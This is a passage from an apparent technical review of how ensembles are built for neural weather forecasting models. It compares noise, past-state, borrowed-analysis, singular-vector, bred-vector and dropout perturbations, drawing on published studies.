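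An ensemble can therefore still be useful even if the model lacks a butterfly effect. Initial perturbations the size of real analysis errors, such as those borrowed from ECMWF, should grow at a reasonable rate in a neural model. The ensemble may still have too little spread, however. In some of the neural models, DKE fell slightly at first because the network smoothed away part of the small-scale differences. An ensemble that loses spread early stays too narrow even if its spread then grows at the correct rate. The ensemble also lacks the variance that the training loss averages away.

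Initial perturbations that are too small are also a bigger problem in neural models. In ICON, an ensemble whose initial differences were a thousandth of the right size made up much of the shortfall within half a day, because storms amplified those differences. Pangu-Weather has no such mechanism, so its perturbations need to be the right size from the start.

Selz and Craig warn that small-scale error growth may matter more on particular days. Heavy thunderstorms over North America and tropical cyclones that turn into mid-latitude storms can degrade forecasts downstream, and physics-based centres associate both with sudden drops in forecast skill. An ensemble could have a good average spread-skill ratio and still be overconfident on those days. The three-day experiments all began from a single date, so they cannot show how often this happens.

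## How well do simple changes to the starting state represent uncertainty?

The simplest ways to perturb the starting state need no retraining and only a few lines of code. In published tests, their scores have ranged from almost as good as those of ECMWF's ensemble to about as poor as those of a single forecast.

### Four recipes

The easiest recipe is independent Gaussian noise. For each member, the user adds a random number to every value in the starting state:

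$$\mathbf{x}^{(m)} = \mathbf{x} + \gamma\, s\, \boldsymbol{\xi}^{(m)}$$

Here $s$ is the variable's standard deviation, $\gamma$ sets the size of the noise, and $\boldsymbol{\xi}^{(m)}$ holds a separate draw from a standard normal distribution for each grid point and variable in member $m$. The NVIDIA-led *FourCastNet* (2022) used $\gamma = 0.3$. Temperature at 2 metres has a standard deviation of about 20 °C over the globe and the seasons, so this setting adds noise of about 6 °C at each grid point, independent of the noise at the next point 28 km away.

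Perlin noise comes from computer graphics and varies smoothly over the map. The method lays a coarse lattice over the globe and puts a randomly oriented arrow at each corner. Each grid point's value blends the influence of the four arrows around it. *Ensemble Graph Neural Networks for Probabilistic Sea Surface Temperature Forecasting* (2026) explains that the lattice spacing controls how far the noise stays correlated, and that its smoothness avoids spurious fine detail. For Pangu-Weather, Bi, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks*, added up three layers of this noise, with 12, 24 and 48 lattice cells along each axis and amplitudes of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The largest cells measure 30° of longitude by 15° of latitude, roughly 3,300 by 1,700 km at the equator.

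A third recipe takes its perturbations from past weather. The user picks two past dates at random, subtracts one day's weather from the other's and rescales the result:

$$\mathbf{x}^{(m)} = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\frac{\mathbf{y}_1-\mathbf{y}_2}{\lVert\mathbf{y}_1-\mathbf{y}_2\rVert}$$

The denominator measures the total energy of the difference, so $\alpha$ alone sets the size of the perturbation. Magnusson and colleagues proposed this method for physics-based ensembles in 2009, and Bülte and colleagues applied it to neural models. Bülte and colleagues took both dates from the same calendar month as the forecast, to match the season, and from different years, to make the two states nearly independent.

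The last recipe takes the 50 perturbed states from which the members of ECMWF's IFS ENS start, interpolates them to the network's grid and runs the network once from each. Only this recipe includes information about how uncertain today's analysis is, which comes from ECMWF's repeated estimations and singular vectors. Gaussian noise, Perlin noise and past differences have the same typical size whatever today's weather is, so any change in spread from one day to the next must come from the forecast model.

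### Why unbalanced noise may die out

Independent noise breaks a relationship that holds nearly everywhere outside the tropics. In large weather systems the wind blows along the contours of a Z500 map rather than across them, because the effect of the Earth's rotation nearly cancels the push from high pressure to low:

$$f\,v \approx \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial x}$$

In this equation $\Phi$ is the geopotential, $v$ the south–north wind, $x$ the distance eastwards and $f$ the strength of the effect of the Earth's rotation, about 0.0001 per second in middle latitudes. If the geopotential rises by 10 m²/s² over 100 km eastwards, balance requires a south–north wind of 1 m/s.

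Z500 varies by about 3,300 m²/s² over the globe and the seasons. Gaussian noise with $\gamma = 0.3$ therefore changes the difference between neighbouring grid points by about 1,400 m²/s². The wind would have to blow at about 500 m/s to balance that difference, but the recipe adds wind noise of only a few metres per second, in a random direction.

In the real atmosphere, air immediately starts moving to even out such an imbalance. This sets off fast gravity waves that carry most of the disturbance away within hours, leaving only the small part that happened to be balanced. A neural network has no equations for gravity waves, so we can't predict from physics alone how it will respond to unbalanced input. It will probably damp the disturbance, because its training data contain little unbalanced input and a loss based on average error favours smoothing out detail that has no predictive value.

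Differences between past weather maps avoid most of this problem because the balance equation is linear. If two maps satisfy it, so does any constant multiple of their difference. Bülte and colleagues call this the method's main advantage.

Even noise that survives may grow slowly, because it is spread across almost every possible direction. Suppose that only 1,000 independent combinations of the 70 million numbers in Pangu-Weather's state grow during a forecast. Independent noise puts 1/70,000 of its variance into those combinations, so the growing part starts at about 1/265 of the noise's total size. If that part doubles every two days, it takes about 16 days to become as large as the original noise. A perturbation that already looks like weather puts a far larger share of its variance into growing patterns.

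Making the noise smooth made little difference in Pangu-Weather. Perlin noise is smooth, but if each variable gets its own pattern, wind and pressure still do not match. Bülte and colleagues tried Perlin noise in early experiments and saw negligible differences from independent Gaussian noise. Hassanzadeh and colleagues got the same results on error growth with either type of noise.

### An early test on a small network

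Scher and Messori (preprint 2020, journal version February 2021) compared several ways of making an ensemble from a neural weather model. Their network was tiny by later standards. It forecast only Z500 over the Northern Hemisphere on a 2.5° grid, so its state held about 5,000 numbers. They trained it on ERA5 data from 1976 to 2016 with a squared-error loss and single 6-hour steps, and tested it on forecasts started every second day in 2017 and 2018.

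They built four kinds of ensemble:

- Random noise: 100 members, each with independent Gaussian noise in the starting state. The noise was rescaled so that it averaged exactly zero over the ensemble.
- Singular vectors: 100 members whose starting states differ by random mixtures of the patterns that the network amplifies most, in mirrored pairs.
- Retraining: the same network trained from different random starting weights and with the training samples in a different order. Some versions did badly beyond the first few steps, so the pair trained 50 and kept the 20 that were best at 60 hours on the last year of the training data.
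- Dropout: 100 runs of one network that had no dropout during training, with a small random share of its units switched off in each forecast.

Three of the four have settings to tune. Scher and Messori chose the values that gave the best result at 60 hours, separately for three scores:

| Score to optimise | Random noise | Singular vectors: size, number and growth period | Units switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
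| Error of the ensemble mean | 0.03 | 0.3, 40, 24 hours | 0.1% |
| CRPS | 0.10 | 0.3, 60, 24 hours | 0.1% |
| Correlation of spread with error | 0.30 | 3.0, 100, 48 hours | 1% |

The noise sizes are in standard deviations of Z500. Several of these values lie at the edge of the range Scher and Messori tried. For instance, they tested no dropout rate below 0.1%, so a smaller one might have done better.

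With all four methods, the ensemble mean had a lower error than the single-forecast baseline, which was the average error of the 20 retrained networks, each run on its own. Retraining improved both the error of the mean and the CRPS the most, and the other three methods were similar to each other. When tuned for the error of the mean, all four had similar spread.

A lower error of the mean is weak evidence that an ensemble represents uncertainty, since smoothing alone lowers it. The similar scores of random noise and singular vectors are more informative. Random noise usually makes a poor ensemble in physics-based models, and Scher and Messori called its success here perhaps surprising. One likely reason is that their network forecast only one variable, so the noise had no wind field to put out of balance. The starting state also had 5,000 numbers instead of 70 million, which made the noise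 much less likely to miss the patterns that grow.

Scher and Messori gave a stronger reason for caution. Errors in a chaotic system should grow exponentially during a forecast, but their network's errors did not. They took this as a sign that the network did not model the atmosphere's dynamics, and warned that their findings might not apply to a future network that was both skilful and chaotic. The spread of such an ensemble could match the size of the forecast errors even if the ensemble behaved quite unlike real weather. Results from this network are therefore weak evidence about which method suits later models, in which errors of realistic size do grow.

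### Two tests with 100 members

FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather have both been used to run large ensembles, which their speed makes practical. FourCastNet can produce a 100-member, 24-hour forecast in 7 seconds on one computer with four graphics processors. The FourCastNet paper compares the unperturbed forecast with the mean of 100 runs started from 2018 ERA5 states, each with added Gaussian noise of size 0.3. The mean was slightly worse before about 48 hours, but clearly better beyond about 70 hours for west–east wind at 10 metres and beyond 100 hours for Z500.

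*FourCastNet* attributes the early loss to averaging, which smooths out fine detail. The noise itself may also contribute, because the average of 100 noisy starting states still differs from ERA5 by about 0.03 standard deviations, or 100 m²/s² for Z500.

Bi and colleagues ran Pangu-Weather 100 times, once unperturbed and 99 times with Perlin noise, also for 2018. The ensemble mean was again slightly worse than the single forecast at one day, but better at five to seven days. The earlier preprint, *Pangu-Weather* (2022), reports that the ensemble mean reduced day-7 RMSE from 500 to 451 m²/s² (10%) for Z500 and from 3.48 to 2.96 m/s (15%) for west–east wind at 10 metres.

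Averaging alone could explain these gains, which are well below the 29% limit that follows from Leith's factor. Neither test compared its ensemble with a physics-based one on probabilistic scores. Bi and colleagues did compute the spread-skill ratio, which was below 1.

### Three recipes for Pangu-Weather over Europe

Bülte and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of ways to add uncertainty to a modern deterministic model, in a 2024 preprint since published in a journal. They ran 50-member ensembles of Pangu-Weather from midnight UTC on every day of 2022, with forecasts every 6 hours out to 186 hours. The perturbations covered the whole globe, but the scores cover only Europe, on a 0.25° grid. They used ERA5 as the truth and compared the results with IFS ENS, which also has 50 members. They also tested two statistical methods that learn the uncertainty from past errors.

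The table gives the average CRPS for three of the five variables, with lower values better. The Z500 values are in hundreds of m²/s².

| Variable and lead time | IFS ENS | Past differences | Gaussian noise | Borrowed states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z500, 6–48 hours | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 1.71 |
| Z500, 48–120 hours | 1.21 | 1.26 | 1.75 | 2.52 |
| Z500, beyond 120 hours | 2.91 | 3.00 | 4.29 | 4.73 |
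| Temperature at 2 m (°C), 6–48 hours | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Temperature at 2 m (°C), 48–120 hours | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 1.22 |
| Temperature at 2 m (°C), beyond 120 hours | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.51 | 1.57 |
| West–east wind at 10 m (m/s), 6–48 hours | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| West–east wind at 10 m (m/s), 48–120 hours | 0.96 | 1.03 | 1.39 | 1.54 |
| West–east wind at 10 m (m/s), beyond 120 hours | 1.54 | 1.59 | 2.31 | 2.09 |

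Perturbations built from differences between past states scored close to IFS ENS at all lead times. Beyond 120 hours they were 3% worse for Z500, compared with 47% for Gaussian noise and 63% for borrowed starting states. In the first two days they beat IFS ENS by 12% on 2-metre temperature. Part of that lead comes from scoring against ERA5, and Bülte and colleagues acknowledge that the rankings might change if forecasts were scored against ECMWF's own analysis.

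Beyond 120 hours, CRPS was higher with Gaussian noise than with past differences, by 43% for Z500, 41% for temperature at 2 metres and 45% for wind. These increases look like the CRPS penalty for a forecast with almost no spread, which is about 41%. The noise was tiny ($\gamma = 0.001$), so the 50 runs probably stayed close together for most of the forecast.

None of the three methods gave enough spread overall. In PIT histograms for ten randomly chosen grid points, all three were clearly under-dispersed for 2-metre temperature and 10-metre wind. For Z500, past differences were better calibrated, while the other two were under-dispersed and biased. In spread-error plots for the two temperature variables, the perturbed ensembles had far less spread than error. Past differences could still come within a few percent of IFS ENS on CRPS because CRPS also depends on accuracy.

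The study repeated the experiment with the original FourCastNet, a less accurate model, and the choice of perturbation mattered less. Beyond 120 hours, the CRPS for Z500 was 4.31 with past differences, 4.44 with Gaussian noise and 4.76 with borrowed states. All three were much worse than the 2.91 of IFS ENS, so even the best perturbation did not make up for the model's poorer forecasts.

### Why borrowed states did so badly

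When Pangu-Weather was run from starting states borrowed from ECMWF, the spread between forecasts shrank during the first 24 hours, which Bülte and colleagues found surprising. ECMWF designs these states to spread quickly, which should have made them the most effective method, and they did spread out in ECMWF's own model.

They attribute this to the size of the patterns. Past differences consist of broad features, which grow from the start, while ECMWF's perturbations contain more small ones. Selz and Craig had already seen slow initial growth when they started Pangu-Weather from ECMWF's ensemble of analyses. Chen and colleagues found saturated differences at small scales in IFS ENS, which may also help explain the slow growth, because a network that smooths small features removes much of that spread immediately.

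Suppose that 70% of the starting variance lies in small features, whose variance the network cuts to a quarter each day, and the other 30% lies in large features, whose variance doubles each day. The total variance falls from 1 to 0.78 on day 1, then rises to 1.24 on day 2. The spread, which is the square root of the variance, goes from 1 to 0.88 to 1.12. If all the variance had doubled each day, the spread would have reached 2 by day 2.

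The same thing happened with a different network and a different source of starting states. For the master's thesis *Forecast dispersion and sensitivity in observation-perturbed ensembles of data-driven weather prediction models*, Pena Sánchez (2025) added random errors to observations and used the physics-based model ICON to turn them into a set of starting states with a healthy relationship between spread and error. When she ran FourCastNet version 2 from these states, the spread dropped abruptly within 24 hours and stayed too low for the rest of the forecast. She concluded that the network does not keep and grow the small-scale structures in the starting states well, which fits the unusual smoothness of its forecasts.

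Borrowed states had a second fault, a strong negative bias in 2-metre temperature and especially in Z500, visible from the shortest lead times. The likely cause is that ECMWF's operational analysis differs systematically from ERA5, partly because the two use different grids and so represent mountains differently. The network was trained on ERA5 and its forecasts were verified against ERA5, so every member started with an error in the same direction, which more spread would not correct.

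However, the gap between the analyses probably doesn't fully explain Pangu-Weather's poor score with borrowed states. In the first two days, its CRPS for Z500 was 171 m²/s² with borrowed states and 36 with past differences. FourCastNet scored 71 with borrowed states, slightly better than its 78 with past differences. If the analyses differed enough to cause Pangu-Weather's poor score, FourCastNet should have scored worse with borrowed states too. Pangu-Weather may have performed poorly on unfamiliar input, or the data preparation may have differed between the two experiments.

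A simple change would remove much of the bias. The user can subtract ECMWF's unperturbed analysis from each perturbed state and add the difference to the ERA5 state, rather than replacing the ERA5 state. Weather services have instead trained the network further on operational analyses. AIFS ENS and AIGEFS also use borrowed states and do far better than Pangu-Weather did here, so the poor scores in this study reflect the mixing of two sets of analyses more than a general problem with borrowed states.

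### Why the noise size changed from 0.3 to 0.001

Bülte and colleagues copied the Gaussian noise method from FourCastNet, but early experiments with Pangu-Weather led them to cut the noise level from 0.3 to 0.001, or from about 6 °C to 0.02 °C for temperature at 2 metres. They give no reason beyond better results.

The noise size is mostly a setting for getting a particular network to perform well, since it differs 300-fold between two models trained on the same data. If the noise represented uncertainty in the starting state, the right size would depend on the observations and not on the network.

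FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather process noise differently, but the difference is too small to explain the change. Both begin by merging blocks of neighbouring values, which can average out independent noise. FourCastNet merges blocks of, for example, 8 by 8 grid points, which reduces the noise by up to a factor of 8. Pangu-Weather merges blocks of 4 by 4 points on two levels, which reduces it by up to a factor of 5.7.

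The aims of the two studies matter more. The FourCastNet study measured the error of the ensemble mean, which improved mostly after several days, when the model's error was large and averaging could reduce it. Pangu-Weather's five-day error for Z500 is 297 m²/s², compared with 463 for FourCastNet, so noise can do more harm to its forecasts. Small noise keeps the early forecast accurate but leaves the members too close together, and because tiny differences grow slowly in Pangu-Weather, the members never spread out enough.

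Larger, smoother noise worked better in a later study. Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2025), in *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, ran 50-member ensembles of FuXi, GraphCast and SFNO for August 2022 on a 1° grid. They compared Perlin noise and smooth Gaussian noise, which is correlated between nearby points, with two methods that use the forecast model to find patterns that grow. They first tuned the size of each perturbation and found that the smooth Gaussian noise worked best at 0.35 times each variable's normal variability, and Perlin noise at a quarter of that.

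The two kinds of simple noise did as well as the more elaborate methods, or slightly better. Almeida and colleagues suggest that Gaussian noise did badly in Bülte and colleagues' study because it was too small and not smooth. They conclude that for smooth noise of a suitable size, the size matters more than the pattern. Bülte and colleagues' early experiments found no real difference between Perlin and independent noise, which also suggests that size was the main cause of the poor result.

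The results for extremes were mixed. Almeida and colleagues scored how well each ensemble distinguished days above the 99th percentile from other days, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The score does not measure calibration, since halving every forecast probability would leave it unchanged. In the heatwave in southern China that month, GraphCast with smooth Gaussian noise scored 0.94 one day ahead, close to AIFS ENS at 0.96. For the extreme rain in Pakistan, SFNO stayed below 0.44 with every perturbation. Over the globe, the perturbed ensembles narrowed but did not close the gap to IFS ENS and AIFS ENS.

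### Early spread against later skill

A perturbation to the starting state has to represent the error in that state and also stand in for errors that the model adds later. No single perturbation size can do both well at every lead time.

Suppose the starting state has an error of 1 unit that doubles every two days, and that the model's faults add an independent error of 0.5 units by day 1 and 6 units by day 5. The total error is then 1.5 units on day 1 and 8.2 units on day 5. With perturbations that grow at the same rate as the starting error, the ratio of spread to error is:

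| Size of the starting perturbation | At the start | Day 1 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00, equal to the starting error | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| 1.46, chosen to match day 5 | 1.46 | 1.37 | 1.00 |

Perturbations that match the size of the real error in the starting state leave the ensemble overconfident after a few days. Perturbations large enough to correct that make the forecast look much less certain in the first days than it is, which raises the CRPS for those days. If the perturbation is unbalanced or much larger than the real error, it also pushes the network into states unlike its training data, and the ensemble mean gets worse.

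With noise of 0.2 to 0.3, the ensemble means of FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather were less accurate than their single forecasts at one day, yet Pangu-Weather's spread was still too small for its error. In Scher and Messori's network, the error of the ensemble mean kept rising as the noise increased, while the spread levelled off. The best noise level for the CRPS was about three times the best level for the error of the mean, so an ensemble tuned only for the accuracy of its mean will tend to have too little spread.

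The choice of recipe also matters less as the forecast goes on. Almeida and colleagues estimated how much of the variation between their ensembles came from the recipe and from the model. One day ahead, the recipe explained 30–50% of the variation in spread for most variables. By day 10, the model explained most of it. For the CRPS and the error of the mean, the recipe explained less than 10%. The team had already tuned the size of the changes in each recipe, so these figures do not mean that size is unimportant.

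Centres that run physics-based models face this trade-off too. Pena Sánchez notes that the Canadian weather service enlarged its starting perturbations to get a well-calibrated forecast spread. Bülte and colleagues suggest instead adding smaller perturbations, for example from past weather states, at intervals during the rollout. In the example above, these would represent the model's share of the error as it builds up, so the starting perturbation could stay at its proper size.

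## Do perturbations designed to grow quickly work better?

Most of the size of a simple noise perturbation is in patterns that a neural network soon smooths away. Weather services had a version of this problem with physics-based models in the early 1990s, and they responded by looking for perturbations that grow. Their two best-known methods, singular vectors and bred vectors, also work on neural networks. In tests on Pangu-Weather, singular vectors grew from the first step while noise shrank. But faster growth does not guarantee a better ensemble. In the August 2022 tests by Almeida and colleagues, bred vectors and other elaborate methods did no better than smooth noise.

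### Singular vectors

For a very small change $\mathbf{x}'$ to the starting state, the change in a network's forecast is close to $J\mathbf{x}'$. Here $J$ is the Jacobian, a table of derivatives whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the change in output $i$ per unit change in input $j$. The leading singular vector is the perturbation that maximises

$$\frac{\lVert J\mathbf{x}'\rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{x}'\rVert}$$

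The maximum is the leading singular value, the factor by which this perturbation grows during the forecast. Each later singular vector is the fastest-growing perturbation at right angles to all the earlier ones. Squaring the ratio gives $\mathbf{x}'^{T}J^{T}J\mathbf{x}' / \mathbf{x}'^{T}\mathbf{x}'$, so the singular vectors are the eigenvectors of $J^{T}J$.

Suppose that a state has only two numbers, a wind anomaly and a temperature anomaly, and that one forecast step changes small perturbations according to

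$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 3 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each anomaly fades by 20% per step, but a temperature anomaly also drives the wind. In one step, a perturbation of size 1 in the wind alone shrinks to 0.8. The fastest-growing perturbation of that size is mostly temperature, (0.24, 0.97) in wind and temperature, and it grows to 3.2. The perturbation at right angles to it, (0.97, −0.24), shrinks to 0.2. Random perturbations of size 1 grow to a root mean square of 2.3, which is not much less than the best. The gap is much larger when the state has 70 million numbers and only a few combinations of them grow.

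Scher and Messori combined the leading singular vectors using random weights from a normal distribution cut off at three standard deviations. They added each combination to the starting state for one ensemble member and subtracted it for another, which keeps the ensemble centred on the best estimate of the weather.

Scher and Messori's method takes too much computation for a large model because it needs the full Jacobian, which requires one gradient computation for each output. They needed about 5,000 gradients per starting date, so they used only every second day as a starting date. Pangu-Weather would need about 70 million, and its Jacobian would take up roughly 20 petabytes in single precision.

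Physics-based centres never store the matrix. They run a linearised version of the forecast model and its adjoint, which multiply a perturbation by $J$ and $J^{T}$, but writing and maintaining that extra code takes a great deal of work. Winkler and Denhard (2025), in *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction*, needed only ordinary forecasts. Their method has three steps:

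1. Add random noise to the starting state, run the network for 24 hours and subtract the unperturbed forecast.
2. Remove whatever repeats earlier patterns from this difference, rescale the remainder and use it as the next perturbation.
3. After 96 patterns, summarise the network's response to them in a 96 × 96 matrix, compute the singular vectors of that matrix and convert them back into weather maps.

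This takes about 100 passes through the network instead of 70 million gradients. It finds the fastest-growing combination of the 96 patterns, but perturbations outside those combinations may grow faster.

Winkler and Denhard applied the method to Pangu-Weather's 24-hour network every day from December 2024 to February 2025, perturbing wind and temperature north of 35° N. Random noise shrank sharply in the first step and took about four days to regain its original size, whereas the singular vectors grew from the start. In one January case, the noise developed patterns much like the singular vectors within 48 hours, but by then it had lost most of its size.

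The patterns also appeared in plausible places. Temperature perturbations were concentrated near the surface and wind perturbations around the jet streams, where strong winds and gradients allow rapid growth. When Winkler and Denhard perturbed the whole globe in one case, the patterns moved to the middle latitudes of both hemispheres and vanished from the tropics.

However, the leading singular vector grew only slightly faster than the later ones. Winkler and Denhard suggest that 96 patterns offer limited variety for a region with 13 million variables. They did not run an ensemble, so their results show that the perturbations grow but not whether the spread would match the forecast error.

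### Bred vectors

Breeding needs no derivatives. The forecaster adds a small perturbation to the starting state, runs a perturbed and an unperturbed forecast for a short period, and takes the difference between them. The forecaster then rescales this difference to a set size and adds it to the starting state of the next cycle. Over successive cycles, patterns that grow replace those that shrink.

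*An optimisation approach for analysing nonlinear stability with transition to turbulence* (2014), a review of stability methods in fluid dynamics, explains how breeding differs from a search for optimal growth. Bred vectors are the perturbations that have just grown fastest, which are not necessarily the ones that will grow fastest next. But breeding uses the full model, so it works for perturbations of realistic size, not only very small ones.

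In the two-number example, a perturbation in temperature alone grows 3.1-fold in its first step, but it also turns towards the wind direction. After three breeding cycles, it grows by only 6% in the next step, while the leading singular vector still grows 3.2-fold. The example exaggerates the difference between bred and singular vectors because none of its patterns can keep growing. The real atmosphere has patterns that can, for example in developing storms, and bred vectors tend to settle on those.

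Rescaling the whole globe by one factor lets the perturbation become larger in the winter hemisphere, where storms are stronger and differences grow faster. If differences triple in each cycle there and double in the summer hemisphere, a perturbation that starts out equal in both is 3.4 times as large in the winter hemisphere after three cycles. Hemispheric centred bred vectors avoid this by rescaling each hemisphere separately and blending the two factors in the tropics. "Centred" means that the forecaster both adds and subtracts each vector, as with singular vectors.

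A second refinement, from *Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024), sets the perturbation size separately for each variable. It multiplies the perturbation by the network's root mean square error for that variable at 48 hours, so variables that the network forecasts badly get larger perturbations. The ensemble in that paper also uses several separately trained networks.

Breeding adds little computation to an ensemble. If each cycle takes one 6-hour pass, breeding 25 vectors over three cycles takes fewer than 80 passes, compared with 2,000 for 50 ten-day forecasts.

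### A test on a flood and a heatwave

Almeida and colleagues used both kinds of bred vector to perturb the ERA5 starting states of their 50-member, ten-day ensembles of FuXi, GraphCast and SFNO. They tested the ensembles on the floods in Pakistan that killed more than 1,000 people and a heatwave in southern China that exposed over 360 million people to temperatures above 40 °C.

To score how well the ensembles separated extreme days from others, they counted a day as extreme at a grid point if rainfall or maximum temperature exceeded the local 99th percentile for 1990–2020. The share of members above that level gave the forecast probability. To turn it into a warning, a user has to choose a minimum probability, and each choice gives a hit rate (the share of extreme cases with a warning) and a false-alarm rate (the share of other cases with one). Plotting hit rate against false-alarm rate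 for every choice gives a curve, and the score is

$$\text{ROCSS} = \frac{\text{area under the curve} - 0.5}{0.5}$$

A score of 0.83 corresponds to an area of 0.915, which roughly means that the ensemble gives a random extreme case a higher probability than a random ordinary case 91.5% of the time.

A single forecast either exceeds the threshold or does not, so it has only one point on the curve between the two corners, and its score is its hit rate minus its false-alarm rate. An ensemble can score higher when just a few members cross the threshold in the right places, even if its spread is far too small.

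The study exists in two versions with different conclusions. The first, from November 2025, compared smooth Gaussian noise with the two kinds of bred vector. Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Global Weather Forecasting Models Capture Extreme Events?*, a workshop paper on the floods alone, give the scores for heavy rain over Pakistan:

| Perturbation | FuXi, day 1 | FuXi, day 5 | GraphCast, day 1 | GraphCast, day 5 | SFNO, day 1 | SFNO, day 5 |
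|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (single forecast) | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Bred vectors, scaled by hemisphere | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Bred vectors, also scaled by 48-hour error | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

IFS ENS scored 0.83 on day 1 and 0.86 on day 5. In these results, bred vectors scaled by forecast error were clearly the best perturbation for all three networks. They also did best for the heatwave, where SFNO scored 0.93 one day ahead, close to AIFS ENS at 0.95. The first version concluded that perturbations adapted to the day's weather work best.

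The revised version of May 2026 added Perlin noise as a fourth method and tuned the size of each perturbation. In this version, bred vectors no longer had an advantage. The heatwave score for AIFS ENS also rose from 0.95 to 0.96, so small differences between the two versions mean little.

The size of the noise probably explains most of the reversal. As written in the first version, the recipe multiplied a smooth random field by 0.35 whatever the variable's units, giving 0.35 m²/s² for Z500 and 0.35 Pa for sea-level pressure. These amounts are negligible compared with normal weather variations, which would explain why the Gaussian ensembles had almost no spread and scored nearly the same as a single forecast. Error-scaled bred vectors grew from an initial perturbation of about 30 m²/s² in FuXi's Z500, against 1 m²/s² for those scaled only by hemisphere. The first version therefore compared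 perturbation sizes as much as methods. When the revision made 0.35 a fraction of each variable's normal variability, the Gaussian ensembles caught up.

Some weaknesses were unrelated to the perturbations. SFNO does not forecast rain itself, so Almeida and colleagues obtained it from a second network that uses SFNO's output. NVIDIA trained that network on ERA5 rather than on SFNO's forecasts, which may explain the poor rain scores.

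### Do the fastest-growing patterns look physical?

A perturbation that grows quickly in a network could reflect a real instability in the atmosphere or just a quirk of the network. Researchers can check by putting the same perturbation into a physics-based model.

Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone in Machine Learning Weather*, did this for 12 tropical cyclones in the western North Pacific, none of them in FuXi's training data. They looked for the perturbation that changes the five-day forecast most, without assuming that it stays small:

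$$\max_{\lVert \mathbf{x}'\rVert \le \delta} \lVert M(\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{x}') - M(\mathbf{x}) \rVert$$

$M$ is the five-day FuXi forecast and $\delta$ is the largest perturbation allowed, set close to the estimated analysis error. The team measured the change in wind, temperature and pressure inside a 10° × 10° box around the storm's forecast position. A singular vector solves the same problem when $\delta$ is tiny. For realistic sizes, they started from random noise and adjusted it 200 times, each time using the gradient of the final change, computed back through the whole forecast.

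For Typhoon Chanthu, the best perturbation included a patch of cold air south of the storm's centre and wind changes in a low-pressure trough over western China, more than 2,000 km away. It shifted FuXi's five-day forecast of the storm's position by over 1,400 km. The same perturbation moved the storm by a similar distance in WRF, a widely used physics-based model, and the surrounding pressure pattern developed in much the same way.

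Across the 12 storms, FuXi's optimal perturbations grew more in both models than random noise, a mixture of noise and optimal perturbation, or the errors of earlier 36-hour forecasts. Their patterns varied by storm, lying mostly near the centre of Typhoon Chan-hom but reaching far into the surroundings of Maysak.

These results are good evidence that FuXi has learned real sensitivities in the large-scale flow, but they don't show that its perturbations are the fastest-growing ones in WRF. Pu and colleagues did not run the search in WRF, so they could only say that FuXi's patterns did better than the alternatives they tried, and one of those, random noise, is a weak competitor. They also removed features smaller than about 200 km from the gradient, so the experiment provides little evidence about the small scales where neural and physics-based models differ most.

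Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, compared the two kinds of model more directly for one storm, cyclone Xynthia. They computed the sensitivity of the 36-hour forecast to the starting state in a neural model and in a physics-based model, using the adjoint of the physics-based model. The two sets of sensitivities had very similar structures, and the perturbations had similar effects on the forecast.

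The same gradient method can also search for the change to the initial state that most reduces a past forecast's error. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) does this by tracing the error back through every 6-hour step of GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim found that the resulting states helped Pangu-Weather far less than GraphCast. This does not contradict the cyclone results, because a search for the lowest error can exploit changes that cancel a particular network's faults, while a search for the fastest growth mostly finds places where the weather itself is unstable. Two good models can be sensitive in the same places and still need different corrections.

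### Is it the perturbation or the network that limits the spread?

Neural networks remove some perturbations almost at once. Winkler and Denhard link this to Pangu-Weather's design, which compresses the weather into a much smaller internal representation and so filters out detail it can't predict. When Vonich and Hakim optimised starting states for GraphCast, the states could pick up fine-grained noise, because the network damped it in the first step and it barely affected the forecast error. They had to add a penalty to keep the noise out.

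Perturbations designed to grow quickly avoid the initial shrinking of noise, which matters most in the first few days. But a user can also compensate for the shrinking by starting with larger noise. Suppose that noise takes four days to return to its original size, while a singular vector of the same initial size doubles every two days. By day 4 the singular vector is four times as large. In Pangu-Weather the growth rate hardly depends on the size of a perturbation, so noise that starts four times as large should have caught up by then. This would help explain why tuning removed the advantage of bred vectors. Larger noise disturbs the initial state more, but smooth noise can start smaller because the network damps less of it.

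Damping cannot fully explain why there is too little spread later in the forecast. Pu and colleagues moved a typhoon in a FuXi forecast by more than 1,400 km with a perturbation about as large as today's analysis errors, so large-scale differences can grow very quickly in that model. But an ensemble should not consist only of such worst cases, because its perturbations have to resemble likely errors in the starting state, and most of those grow more slowly.

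In the first version of the August 2022 study, forecasts from a single starting date showed less variance between members in the perturbed ensembles than in IFS ENS at every scale. The small size of the perturbations may explain part of this. However, the networks' global scores converged after about five days, and in the revised version the choice of network explained most of the differences in spread by day 10. *Huge Ensembles Part I* also found that bred vectors alone gave too little spread at three to five days.

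The design and size of the perturbation therefore matter most at the start, and the network's limits matter more from about day 5. By then, much of the forecast error comes from faults in the network and from its training, which made it average over possible outcomes. Perturbations to the initial conditions represent neither source of error, however fast they grow.

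## Does Monte Carlo dropout give calibrated spread?

Monte Carlo dropout randomly switches off some of the network's internal units in each run, which varies the network instead of the starting state. In a network trained only to minimise average error, this gave 13–40% of the spread needed to match the errors. Three groups have since trained networks on the CRPS with dropout left on. They report spread-skill ratios between about 0.85 and 0.99, but these are for several networks combined.

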